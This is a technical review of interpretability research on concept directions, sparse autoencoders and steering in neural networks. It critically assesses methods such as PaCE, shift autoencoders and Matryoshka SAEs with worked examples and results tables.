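Erogullari and colleagues use the stable AUROC as evidence that the new directions still represent their concepts. But AUROC measures only detection, and the best direction for detecting a feature is often the wrong one for adding it. The table below uses the network that stores beards and neckties 53 degrees apart, again assuming that their values have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5. If the two concepts are equally common, turning their mixed directions apart by equal amounts gives the beard direction in the third row. The last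 column shows how much necktie each direction adds along with one unit of beard.

| Beard direction | Correlation of score with true beard value | Necktie coordinate added |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1.3, 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Representation vector a₁, (1, 0) | 0.93 | 0 |
| After separation, (0.95, −0.32) | 0.97 | −0.33 |
| Dual vector b₁, (1, −0.75) | 1.00 | −0.6 |

Separation improves detection but moves the direction past a₁, the vector that would add only a beard. Adding a beard also added half a necktie before separation, but removed a third of one afterwards. AUROC can therefore rise even when the direction is distorted. The same effect may explain why AUROC rose at the start of training, since the original directions were differences of means, which aren't designed for detection. Erogullari and colleagues instead attribute the rise to fitting the directions jointly.

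AUROC can't distinguish this case from the earlier one, in which the network stored the two concepts at a right angle and the same rotation recovered both vectors.

The average also hides losses for individual concepts. In VGG16, "Pale Skin" gained the most AUROC, "Black Hair" hardly changed and "Young" lost the most. The loss for "Young" makes sense if the classifier recognises age partly by grey hair, baldness and bags under the eyes. These all have their own labels in CelebA, so a direction for youth that is perpendicular to theirs contains less information about age. A researcher could use the weight β to exempt such pairs, but would need other evidence about which overlaps are genuine.

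The strongest evidence for the method comes from a test of how it affects a classifier's decisions. Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40 percent of the portraits of people with blond hair and on 0.5 percent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the portraits with timestamps and a tenth of those without. A VGG16 model trained to recognise blond hair learned to rely on the timestamp, and did poorly when every test portrait had one. They then tried to correct the model by subtracting the timestamp's component from its representations.

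With the original timestamp direction, accuracy improved slightly on portraits with timestamps but fell considerably on clean portraits. With the separated direction, the model did well on both. Image heatmaps also showed that, with the separated direction, more of the timestamp score came from the timestamp itself and less from the box.

The loss of accuracy on the clean portraits is more likely due to blond hair than to the overlap with the box, which can't directly explain it because those portraits contained neither boxes nor timestamps. If one portrait in six shows blond hair, then 94 percent of the portraits with timestamps do, compared with 11 percent of the rest. The difference of means for the timestamp therefore includes 0.83 units of the blond-hair vector, and subtracting that difference removes much of the information the classifier uses. Making the timestamp direction perpendicular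 to the blond-hair direction preserves that information.

This is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the directions need to be at right angles. A multiple regression on all the labels would also remove the blond-hair component, while leaving any overlap that comes from the network itself. Erogullari and colleagues compare their directions only with the original ones, so their test doesn't show whether regression or LEACE would have done as well. They could also have compared the model's representations of the same portrait with and without a timestamp, as Pahde and colleagues did, to check which direction was closer to the true one.

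### Removing terms from a sparse sum

Luo and colleagues leave overlapping directions as they are. Their method, PaCE, writes each representation as a weighted sum of many concept directions plus a remainder, sets the weights of unwanted concepts to zero and adds everything back together. They keep the remainder because it may contain useful information, such as grammar, that none of the concepts cover.

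To build the list, Luo and colleagues took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts. GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios for each word. They then computed the differences between a model's representations of these scenarios and its representations of other words' scenarios, and used the first principal component as the word's direction. For each task, GPT-4 judged which concepts were undesirable. The experiments used the first 10,000 concepts and usually removed the 50 that GPT-4 ranked as most undesirable.

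The weights c for a representation z minimise

½‖z − Dc‖² + α(τ‖c‖₁ + ½(1 − τ)‖c‖²)

where the columns of D are the directions and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A τ of 1 penalises only absolute values, which favours sparse solutions, and a τ of 0 penalises only squares. Luo and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

Besides orthogonal removal, they present vector addition, which subtracts a fixed multiple of a direction, as a special case of their method. For this they consider a single direction v of length 1 with a squared penalty λc² added to the error ‖z − cv‖². The weight is then

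c = (z · v) / (1 + λ)

With a positive λ, this is orthogonal removal at reduced strength, and the amount removed depends on how much of v is in z. Vector addition instead subtracts the same amount from every input. The two match exactly only if λ varies by input, so vector addition is a special case only in a loose sense.

The main test used prompts designed to make Llama-2 chat models (2023) produce harmful answers. An automatic scorer rated the safety of the responses in nine categories. PaCE did best in all nine with the 13-billion-parameter model and in six with the 7-billion-parameter model. To check for side effects, Luo and colleagues applied the same edits while the models answered MMLU, a set of harmless exam questions.

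| Method | MMLU accuracy, 7B | MMLU accuracy, 13B | Seconds per response, 7B | Seconds per response, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.4 | 54.9 | 12.4 | 20.7 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 15.4 | 52.1 | – | – |
| Vector addition | 29.0 | 51.6 | 16.3 | 29.1 |
| Orthogonal removal | 34.1 | 52.9 | 143.7 | 221.6 |
| PaCE | 37.1 | 54.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |

PaCE lowered the smaller model's score by 6.3 percentage points, while orthogonal removal lowered it by 9.3 points. PaCE did less damage even though it removed 50 concepts and orthogonal removal removed only one, "harmful". PaCE's speed advantage is less convincing. Orthogonal removal needs only one dot product and one subtraction per representation, so a response that takes almost 12 times as long suggests a slow implementation.

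A separate test used an automatic scorer to measure how often answers about social groups avoided negative sentiment. For groups defined by gender, PaCE raised the smaller model's score from 51.5 to 66.2, while orthogonal removal raised it to 54.9. PaCE had the best scores for gender, occupation and nationality in both models.

PaCE removed more concepts than the other methods, so the safety results don't isolate the benefit of the oblique projection. In a test that added the parts of PaCE one by one, the smaller model's safety score was 57.6 percent with 10,000 concepts on the list and only "harmful" removed. Removing the ten concepts that GPT-4 ranked highest gave 65.1 percent, and removing the top 50 gave 76.5 percent. Much of the gain therefore depends on which concepts the method removes and how many.

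Luo and colleagues did not apply the older methods to all 50 concepts, arguing that doing so without first decomposing the representation would change it too much and harm the model's command of language. This concern is reasonable if the concepts are subtracted one at a time. A fairer comparison would have removed all 50 at once by projecting the representation onto the subspace perpendicular to all 50 directions, which subtracts any shared part only once.

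PaCE also relies on the weights to identify the concepts in a sentence correctly. Luo and colleagues argue that a sparse sum should represent the phrase "killing time" with harmless concepts such as "spend" and "time", so removing "kill" would have little effect. This is plausible, but it assumes that the list contains the right concepts and that the sparsest explanation is the true one. With 10,000 directions in 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, many other combinations can reproduce the same representation.

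The results give only modest support for sparsity. In another comparison, the mixed penalty reached a safety score of 72.0 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the sparse penalty alone and 68.9 percent for the squared penalty alone, which generally gives every concept a non-zero weight. We also can't tell from safety scores whether the weights are correct, because an edit that removes too much may still make an answer safer. A more direct test would remove one concept from sentences with known combinations of concepts, such as "red apple", and measure how much of the other remains.

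## Separating features without labels, in theory and in experiments with known features

The methods above start from labels, antonyms or prompts that name the concepts. A researcher who doesn't know which concepts a network represents has to find the directions from the representations alone. This is possible only if the features are identifiable, meaning that only one set of features, up to order and scale, fits both the data and the assumptions. If several sets fit, a method can match the data perfectly and still return directions that mix beard with necktie.

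### Why covariances are not enough

Suppose that a network stores beards and neckties as x = Az, where the columns of A are the representation vectors and the entries of z are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance matrix of the representations is then Σ = AAᵀ, and whitening gives

Σ^(−1/2)x = Qz, where QQᵀ = I

The whitened data therefore equal the true values z after an unknown rotation Q, possibly with a reflection. The covariance of Qz is the identity matrix for every Q, so we can't determine Q from covariances. Q has one unknown angle in two dimensions and about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. Principal components analysis gives one answer by requiring orthogonal directions and ranking them by variance, but the concepts need not follow either rule.

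For example, let beard and necktie each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The whitened portraits form four equal clusters at the corners of a square. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (beard + necktie)/√2 and (beard − necktie)/√2, which also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds the right axes by assuming that the true values are statistically independent. The rotated readings are not independent, because whenever one is zero the other is nonzero. Only the original axes, in any order and with either sign, give independent readings.

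The method also needs non-Gaussian values. Two independent Gaussian values with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the data don't determine the correct rotation. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian values are identifiable. There is generally no such result for non-linear mixtures.

Correlated concepts, such as beards and neckties in the portraits, violate ICA's assumption of independence. An ICA algorithm that starts by whitening can return only uncorrelated readings, so its readings cannot all match the true values.

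### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Before researchers turned to language models, they studied this problem as disentanglement. In a disentangled representation, changing one factor of an image, such as an object's colour, changes only one of the learned numbers. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that images alone can't guarantee such a representation.

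Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many invertible functions mix every such factor into every output but leave the joint distribution unchanged. One such function converts each factor into a Gaussian variable, rotates these variables and converts them back. A model that builds the same images from the mixed factors fits the data exactly as well as the true model. ICA avoids the problem by allowing only linear mixtures, whereas this function is non-linear unless the factors are Gaussian.

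The theorem applies to arbitrary data, so a method may still succeed on images that suit its assumptions. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders to find out how often this happens. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them, while a penalty keeps the numbers close to a fixed distribution in which they are independent. They tested six versions of the method, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven sets of images with known factors such as shape and position.

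The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed. Settings that scored best with one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7 percent of trials when the images and the metric stayed the same. This fell to 59.3 percent on different images, and to 54.9 percent when the metric also changed. Some of the 12,000 models separated the factors well, but reconstruction error and other criteria that need no labels did not reliably identify them.

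### Training on correlated factors

Those images had independent factors by design. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) instead uses data in which pairs of factors are correlated. For example, taller people tend to have longer feet. A model with separate, independent numbers for height and foot length would also generate tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data, so it fits worse than a model that mixes the two factors. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the model's numbers are independent but the true factors are not, the model can fit the data perfectly only by mixing the factors. The proof assumes that a smooth invertible function can turn the true factors into independent ones.

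They trained 2,880 models with the same six methods and scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate in the learned representations. A higher score means the two factors are more mixed.

| Images and correlated factors | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
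| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Mixing increased with correlation in all three sets, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D. In the best model trained on the strongly correlated Shapes3D images, one number increased when size and angle increased together, and another measured departures from that pattern. These two numbers are much like the sum and difference axes from the beard example.

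Träuble and colleagues largely solved the problem with 100 labelled images, which they used to fit a linear regression from the two mixed numbers to the true factors. This lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 under strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under medium correlation. With 10,000 labels, the scores were 0.15 and 0.10. The linear correction failed in some cases, for example with colours, which have no natural order.

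Unlabelled pairs of images worked even better. The two images in each pair differed in a single factor, and the model was not told which. Models trained on these pairs often separated the factors perfectly, however strong the correlation. The pairs didn't break the correlation either, because when the object's size changed, the new size was one that occurs with the same viewing angle. The changes were therefore usually small, but they still showed that size can change while the angle stays fixed.

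### Learning from differences between texts

Sparse shift autoencoders apply this idea to language models. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on differences between the representations of two texts. Concepts that stay the same cancel out, so if the network stores concepts linearly, the difference is

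x′ − x = A(z′ − z)

and only the columns of A for concepts that changed contribute to it. For example, descriptions of a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one differ in three concepts but share the shape and the object.

The autoencoder's linear encoder turns the difference into a list of estimated changes, and its linear decoder rebuilds the difference from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of non-zero entries in the list. Joshi and colleagues prove that without this limit, the estimated changes equal the true ones only up to an invertible linear map, so each estimate may still mix several true changes. If the limit equals the true average number of changes, the estimates match the true changes except for their order and scale.

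For example, suppose that a third of the pairs change only the beard, a third change only the necktie and a third change both, by amounts that vary freely. The true changes have 1.33 non-zero entries on average. If part of the necktie change leaks into the beard entry, pairs that change only the necktie have two non-zero entries instead of one, and the average rises to 1.67. With the sum and difference axes, the average is 2.

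The proof needs four assumptions:

- The network represents concepts linearly.
- Among the concepts that ever change within a pair, no direction is a weighted sum of the others. There can therefore be no more such concepts than dimensions.
- The observed changes span the space of these concepts.
- For any two concepts, some pairs change one but not the other, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

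Concepts may be correlated, and a pair may even change all but one of them. But strict yes-or-no concepts don't meet the continuity condition as stated, though Joshi and colleagues refer to a weaker condition that is also sufficient. To see how fixed-size changes can cause a problem, suppose every change is an increase of exactly one unit. Half the pairs change both beard and necktie, a quarter change only the beard, and a quarter change only the necktie. The true changes have 1.5 non-zero entries on average. Replacing the beard entry with "beard minus necktie" lowers this to 1.25, because the new entry is zero whenever both change, so the sparsest answer is a mixture of the two concepts.

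When the theorem applies, the columns of the decoder are the concepts' representation vectors, and the rows of the encoder are their dual vectors, up to scale.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. They scored it with the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average correlation between each concept and the learned feature matched to it. A perfect score is 1. The table compares their method with four ordinary sparse autoencoders, described below, and with classifiers trained on labels.

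| Data | Shift autoencoder | Ordinary sparse autoencoders | Labelled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, language | 0.91 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, both may change in a pair | 0.89 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.52–0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |

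The largest gain is for correlated concepts. But each pair in that test changed only one of the two concepts, so the differences already separated them, whereas an ordinary autoencoder sees whole representations that contain both. The result is therefore better evidence for using such pairs than for any other part of the method. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, also found that shift autoencoders' scores stayed steady as two concepts became more correlated.

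On the real datasets in the table, the advantage over ordinary autoencoders was smaller, and the labelled classifiers did better. Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice one could pair any two texts at random. But two unrelated texts may differ in hundreds of concepts. Across a large collection, the concepts that change could easily outnumber the dimensions, and then the proof no longer applies.

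### How an ordinary sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no pairs. It tries to rebuild each representation from a few active features out of a large learned set. Researchers call these learned features "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts they are supposed to match. Given a representation x, the SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

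The sparse autoencoder first subtracts a constant vector b_dec from its input. This vector usually ends up near the average representation or the part of it that no latent covers. The encoder W_enc then takes the dot product of the result with one vector per latent and adds a constant to each. The function σ sets most of these values to zero, leaving a few active latents in the vector a. The decoder W_dec multiplies each active latent's value by a second vector for that latent, then adds up the results and b_dec. Each latent therefore has a probe vector in the encoder and a representation vector in the decoder.

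Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few latents active. The average number of active latents per input is called L0. Some SAEs control L0 indirectly with an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the activations. BatchTopK SAEs set it directly by keeping only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so L0 can be a fraction such as 1.8. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

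Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee the right features, even if the directions are already known. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in a 2003 paper that a decomposition is the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If μ is 0.1, this guarantee holds for up to five active features, but if μ is 0.6, it holds for only one. An SAE must also learn the directions, which makes its task harder.

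### Too few latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses artificial data with known features to study what happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. The smallest case can be solved by hand.

Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular features of length 1. In 10 percent of inputs only f₁ is present, in 30 percent both are, and in the rest neither is. The SAE has a single latent of length 1, with the same vector in the encoder and decoder, and no constants. If this vector lies at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, the average squared error is

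0.1 sin²θ + 0.3(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that points along f₁ has an error of 0.30, because it misses f₂ in every input that contains both. A latent halfway between the two has an error of only 0.05. The error is lowest, about 0.046, when the latent is 40 degrees from f₁, at (0.76, 0.65). The correct feature has more than six times the error of this best mixture. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging".

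Mixing also lowers the error when f₁ usually appears alone. If 30 percent of inputs contain only f₁ and 10 percent contain both, the best latent is (0.96, 0.29), with an error of 0.070, compared with 0.10 for a latent along f₁ alone. A sparsity penalty hardly changes either result, because f₂ never appears without f₁ and the latent is therefore active on the same inputs whether or not it includes f₂.

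Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs with the usual constants. The table gives the probability of f₂ in inputs with and without f₁, and what the latent learned.

| Relation between the features | f₂ when f₁ is present | f₂ when f₁ is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ |
| f₂ requires f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
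| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂, or f₁ alone with a strong penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

The difference of means explains most of this pattern. If the latent is active at a fixed level whenever f₁ is present, the decoder vector with the smallest error is the average input with f₁ minus the average input without it. That difference contains f₁ plus 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 units of f₂, from the top row to the bottom. A narrow SAE can therefore mix correlated features just as a direction fitted to labels does. In the independent case, the constant vector absorbed the average amount of f₂, 0.2 units, and the latent stayed correct.

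With two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. But if f₂ appears only with f₁, the second latent introduces a different error, called absorption, in which the latent for f₁ switches off when f₂ is present and the latent for f₂ represents both features. Absorption lowers the number of active latents without increasing the reconstruction error, so the sparsity requirement favours it.

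In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, then continued training two copies, one with 64 added latents and one without. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, training should remove those parts and so shift the old decoder vectors along the new ones. To get the final measure, they subtracted the shift along 64 random directions.

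In Gemma-2-2B, these shifts were much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. They decreased with width but remained at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets. This example fits the theory well, but random directions are a weak baseline for the overall measure. The new latents probably point along high-variance directions, where old vectors might also move for other reasons. The decrease with width is therefore more convincing than the measure staying above zero.

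Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. But the small groups are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Hedging adds parts of specific features to the encoder of a general one, and absorption subtracts them, so Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weight of each group's reconstruction error until the two effects roughly cancelled.

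This gave almost perfect features in an artificial example with three equally common specific features. When their frequencies differed, no single weight worked for all three. In Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each smaller group gave better results than both standard and Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. On one measure of whether the SAE separates concepts such as profession and gender, results were better with larger weights, for reasons that remain unexplained in the paper.

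### Too few active latents

Having enough latents doesn't help if too few of them may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show this with five perpendicular features, each present in 40 percent of inputs, so that two are present on average. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included part of f₀, but none of each other's features. When the correlation was −0.4, they included a negative part of f₀. Stronger correlations produced more mixing, and without correlation there was none. The runs with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct features, so training moved the latents away from them.

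To see why, suppose an input contains both a beard and a necktie, but only the beard latent can be active. Tilting that latent slightly towards the necktie, by an amount ε, lets it rebuild some of the missing necktie. The error falls in proportion to ε on such inputs and rises only in proportion to ε² on all others, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of perpendicular features, whenever L0 is low enough to exclude features that are present.

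The proof doesn't quite match the experiment, because it predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. They probably differ because the proof assumes an SAE without constants. The SAEs in the experiment can add the average amount of each missing feature to every input, so a latent only has to correct for the difference from that average. If bearded men wear fewer neckties than other people, the correction is negative.

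A larger experiment used 50 features, 11 of them active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the features. With an L0 of 18, it learned many correctly and mixed others, and with an L0 of 5, it got every latent wrong. Yet at an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the correct features (4.88). Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have chosen the wrong SAE.

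SAEs that started training with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and rose to 11 did not fully recover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend starting with a high L0.

### Choosing L0 in a real model

In a language model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their vectors become more similar, which raises the average. In the experiment with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0.

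They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also most accurate at detecting known concepts, across more than 100 tasks, when L0 was around 200. Since these tasks have labels and don't use the cosines, the agreement is good evidence that a very low L0 harms real SAEs. Most of the publicly available SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

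The exact optimal L0 is less certain, because in one layer of Gemma the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range, with its minimum well away from the sharp rise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend this measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, together with labelled tests where these exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

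A low average cosine indicates correct features only if the network's own directions are nearly perpendicular. The artificial features were perpendicular in most experiments. In one test, 50 features shared 40 dimensions and so had to overlap. The cosine was still lowest near the true L0, but the overlaps were unrelated to which features occurred together. If a network stores related words close together, as Prieto and colleagues' network did, the SAE with the smallest cosines might have pushed related features too far apart. A training penalty on overlap between decoder vectors would carry the same risk.

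### Why recovery in a toy model does not settle the matter

The two-latent SAE recovered both correlated features, so correlation alone does not prevent separation. But it had exactly as many latents as there were features, and nobody can check whether an SAE trained on a language model does. Even 65,536 latents may be too few, and absorption becomes a greater problem with more latents. Many concepts in language imply others, as "poodle" implies "dog", and this kind of dependence causes absorption.

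A single L0 may not suit every latent either. In BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, most readings were cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a group of unusually high readings appeared at 750. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was already too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each latent's threshold, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

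The artificial data also follow the weighted-sum formula exactly, with one direction per feature, unlike real representations such as the weekday circle. A more realistic test would store features that often occur together at small angles to each other and include some features that depend on others. It would then measure separately whether the SAE recovers each feature's direction and whether it recovers the angles between them.

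## Tests that steer one concept and measure several

Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature can change several concepts even when the feature responds to only one. Mueller and colleagues found this using sentences whose concepts they controlled, in a study that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

The researchers used grammar rules to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could set the correlation between the science and positive labels anywhere from 0 to 1 by oversampling sentences with both. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a feature that mixes the two labels scores worse on them.

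The researchers ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the representations. The ReLU autoencoders keep every positive activation, while the Top-K autoencoders keep only the 128 largest. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between pairs of sentences. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the labels for each concept value.

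### Finding the concepts

The mean correlation coefficient, which Joshi and colleagues also used, matches each concept zⱼ with the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with its label in the training data. If f⁽ʲ⁾ is that feature and there are n concepts, the score is

MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ ρ(f⁽ʲ⁾, zⱼ)

where ρ is the correlation on the test sentences.

The classifiers trained on labels did best by a wide margin until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, although their scores began to fall once it passed 0.5. Shift autoencoders and Top-K autoencoders were the best of the unsupervised methods. Publicly available autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences.

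The shift autoencoders' scores stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. At that correlation, no pair of sentences changes "science" without also changing "positive". This violates one of the assumptions of the theorem behind the method, so the theorem can't explain the steady scores, although Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts them.

Two further scores help explain why the unsupervised methods fell short. Both start from a classifier that predicts the concepts from all the features, and from a measure of how important each feature is to each prediction. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of feature i's importance that belongs to concept j, and Rᵢⱼ the share of concept j's importance that belongs to feature i. Then

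disentanglement of feature i: Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

completeness of concept j: Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts for D and the number of features for C, so both scores run from 0 to 1. With four concepts, a feature has a disentanglement of 1 if it is important for only one concept, 0.77 if its importance is split 90 to 10 between two, and 0 if it is equally important for all four. A concept's completeness is 1 if only one feature is important for predicting it, and 0 if all features are equally important.

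In all the autoencoders, most features tracked one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness). When the researchers limited the number of features a classifier could use, its performance generally levelled off at about ten, but with the ReLU autoencoders it was still improving at 50.

### Steering one feature at a time

High disentanglement suggests that steering a feature should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

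Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Both sums leave out all the values of the steered concept, because making a sentence more scientific necessarily makes it less likely to be news or fantasy. Selectivity is low if a feature changes many other concepts, and independence is low if many other features change that feature's concept. The table gives the average for each kind of autoencoder, with the best single case in brackets.

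| Autoencoder and correlation in its training data | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
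| Shift, 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift, 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the off-target effects add up to more than three times the target effect. Even for the most selective feature, which has a selectivity of 1.29, they add up to 78 percent of the target effect.

These figures look worse than they are because the sums have many terms. The data contain 11 concept values, so if all of them count, steering a sentiment feature has eight possible off-target effects. At a selectivity of 0.29, the average off-target effect is 43 percent of the target effect, and at 0.84 it is 15 percent. A feature that changed the target and the other eight values equally would score 0.125.

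The ReLU autoencoders probably did badly because they were barely sparse. About half of their features were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4 percent or less for Top-K. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about the much sparser autoencoders that researchers normally use.

Increasing the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the average selectivity of Top-K features in Pythia but raised it in Gemma, so correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects. Shift autoencoders produced the best individual results, but they worked on the last layer while the others worked on a middle layer, so the difference might come from the layer and not the type of autoencoder.

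### Additive effects

Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately and together, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. The sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost exactly, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. This suggests that interactions between features inside the network don't explain why steering one feature disturbs several concepts.

Additive effects can still be unselective. Suppose steering the science feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, and steering the positivity feature raises "positive" by 2 and "science" by 1. Steering both raises both log-odds by 3, the sum of the separate effects, even though each feature changes both concepts. Any linear system is additive in this way, but it is selective only if the off-target effects are zero.

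For the shift autoencoders, additivity may follow from the set-up. If the researchers steer the last layer and apply a linear classifier to that layer, the changes in log-odds must add. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, because half the network lies between the steered layer and the classifier.

If effects also grow in proportion to the steering strength, one could cancel the side effects by combining features. In the example, adding 4/3 of the science feature and subtracting 2/3 of the positivity feature raises "science" by 2 and leaves "positive" unchanged. This correction is similar to the inverse Gram matrix, but it uses measured effects instead of cosines. Pan and colleagues tried to include measured effects in their correction for language-model values, but the estimates varied too much between questions to be usable, with a standard deviation almost 12 times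 the mean. Measuring log-odds with a classifier may be less noisy than judging generated text, so the correction might still work in a setting like the one Mueller and colleagues used.

### Features that detect and features that control

The feature that responds to a concept in the input may not be the one that makes the model express that concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored autoencoder features in Gemma-2 models for both roles. They first multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the model's unembeddings to find the 20 tokens the feature promotes most directly.

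The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. The output score measures what happens when one steers the feature strongly after the neutral words "In my experience,". It is the increase in

(1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is that token's rank among the model's predictions, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

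One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and promotes variants of it, so it has a high input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost 0. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it made the model write about hair. High input scores were typical of early layers, high output scores were typical of late layers, and few features scored high on both.

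This distinction differs from the one between probe vectors and representation vectors, since every autoencoder feature has both. The "primary" feature's decoder vector may correctly represent the word the model has just read, but adding it doesn't make the model write that word.

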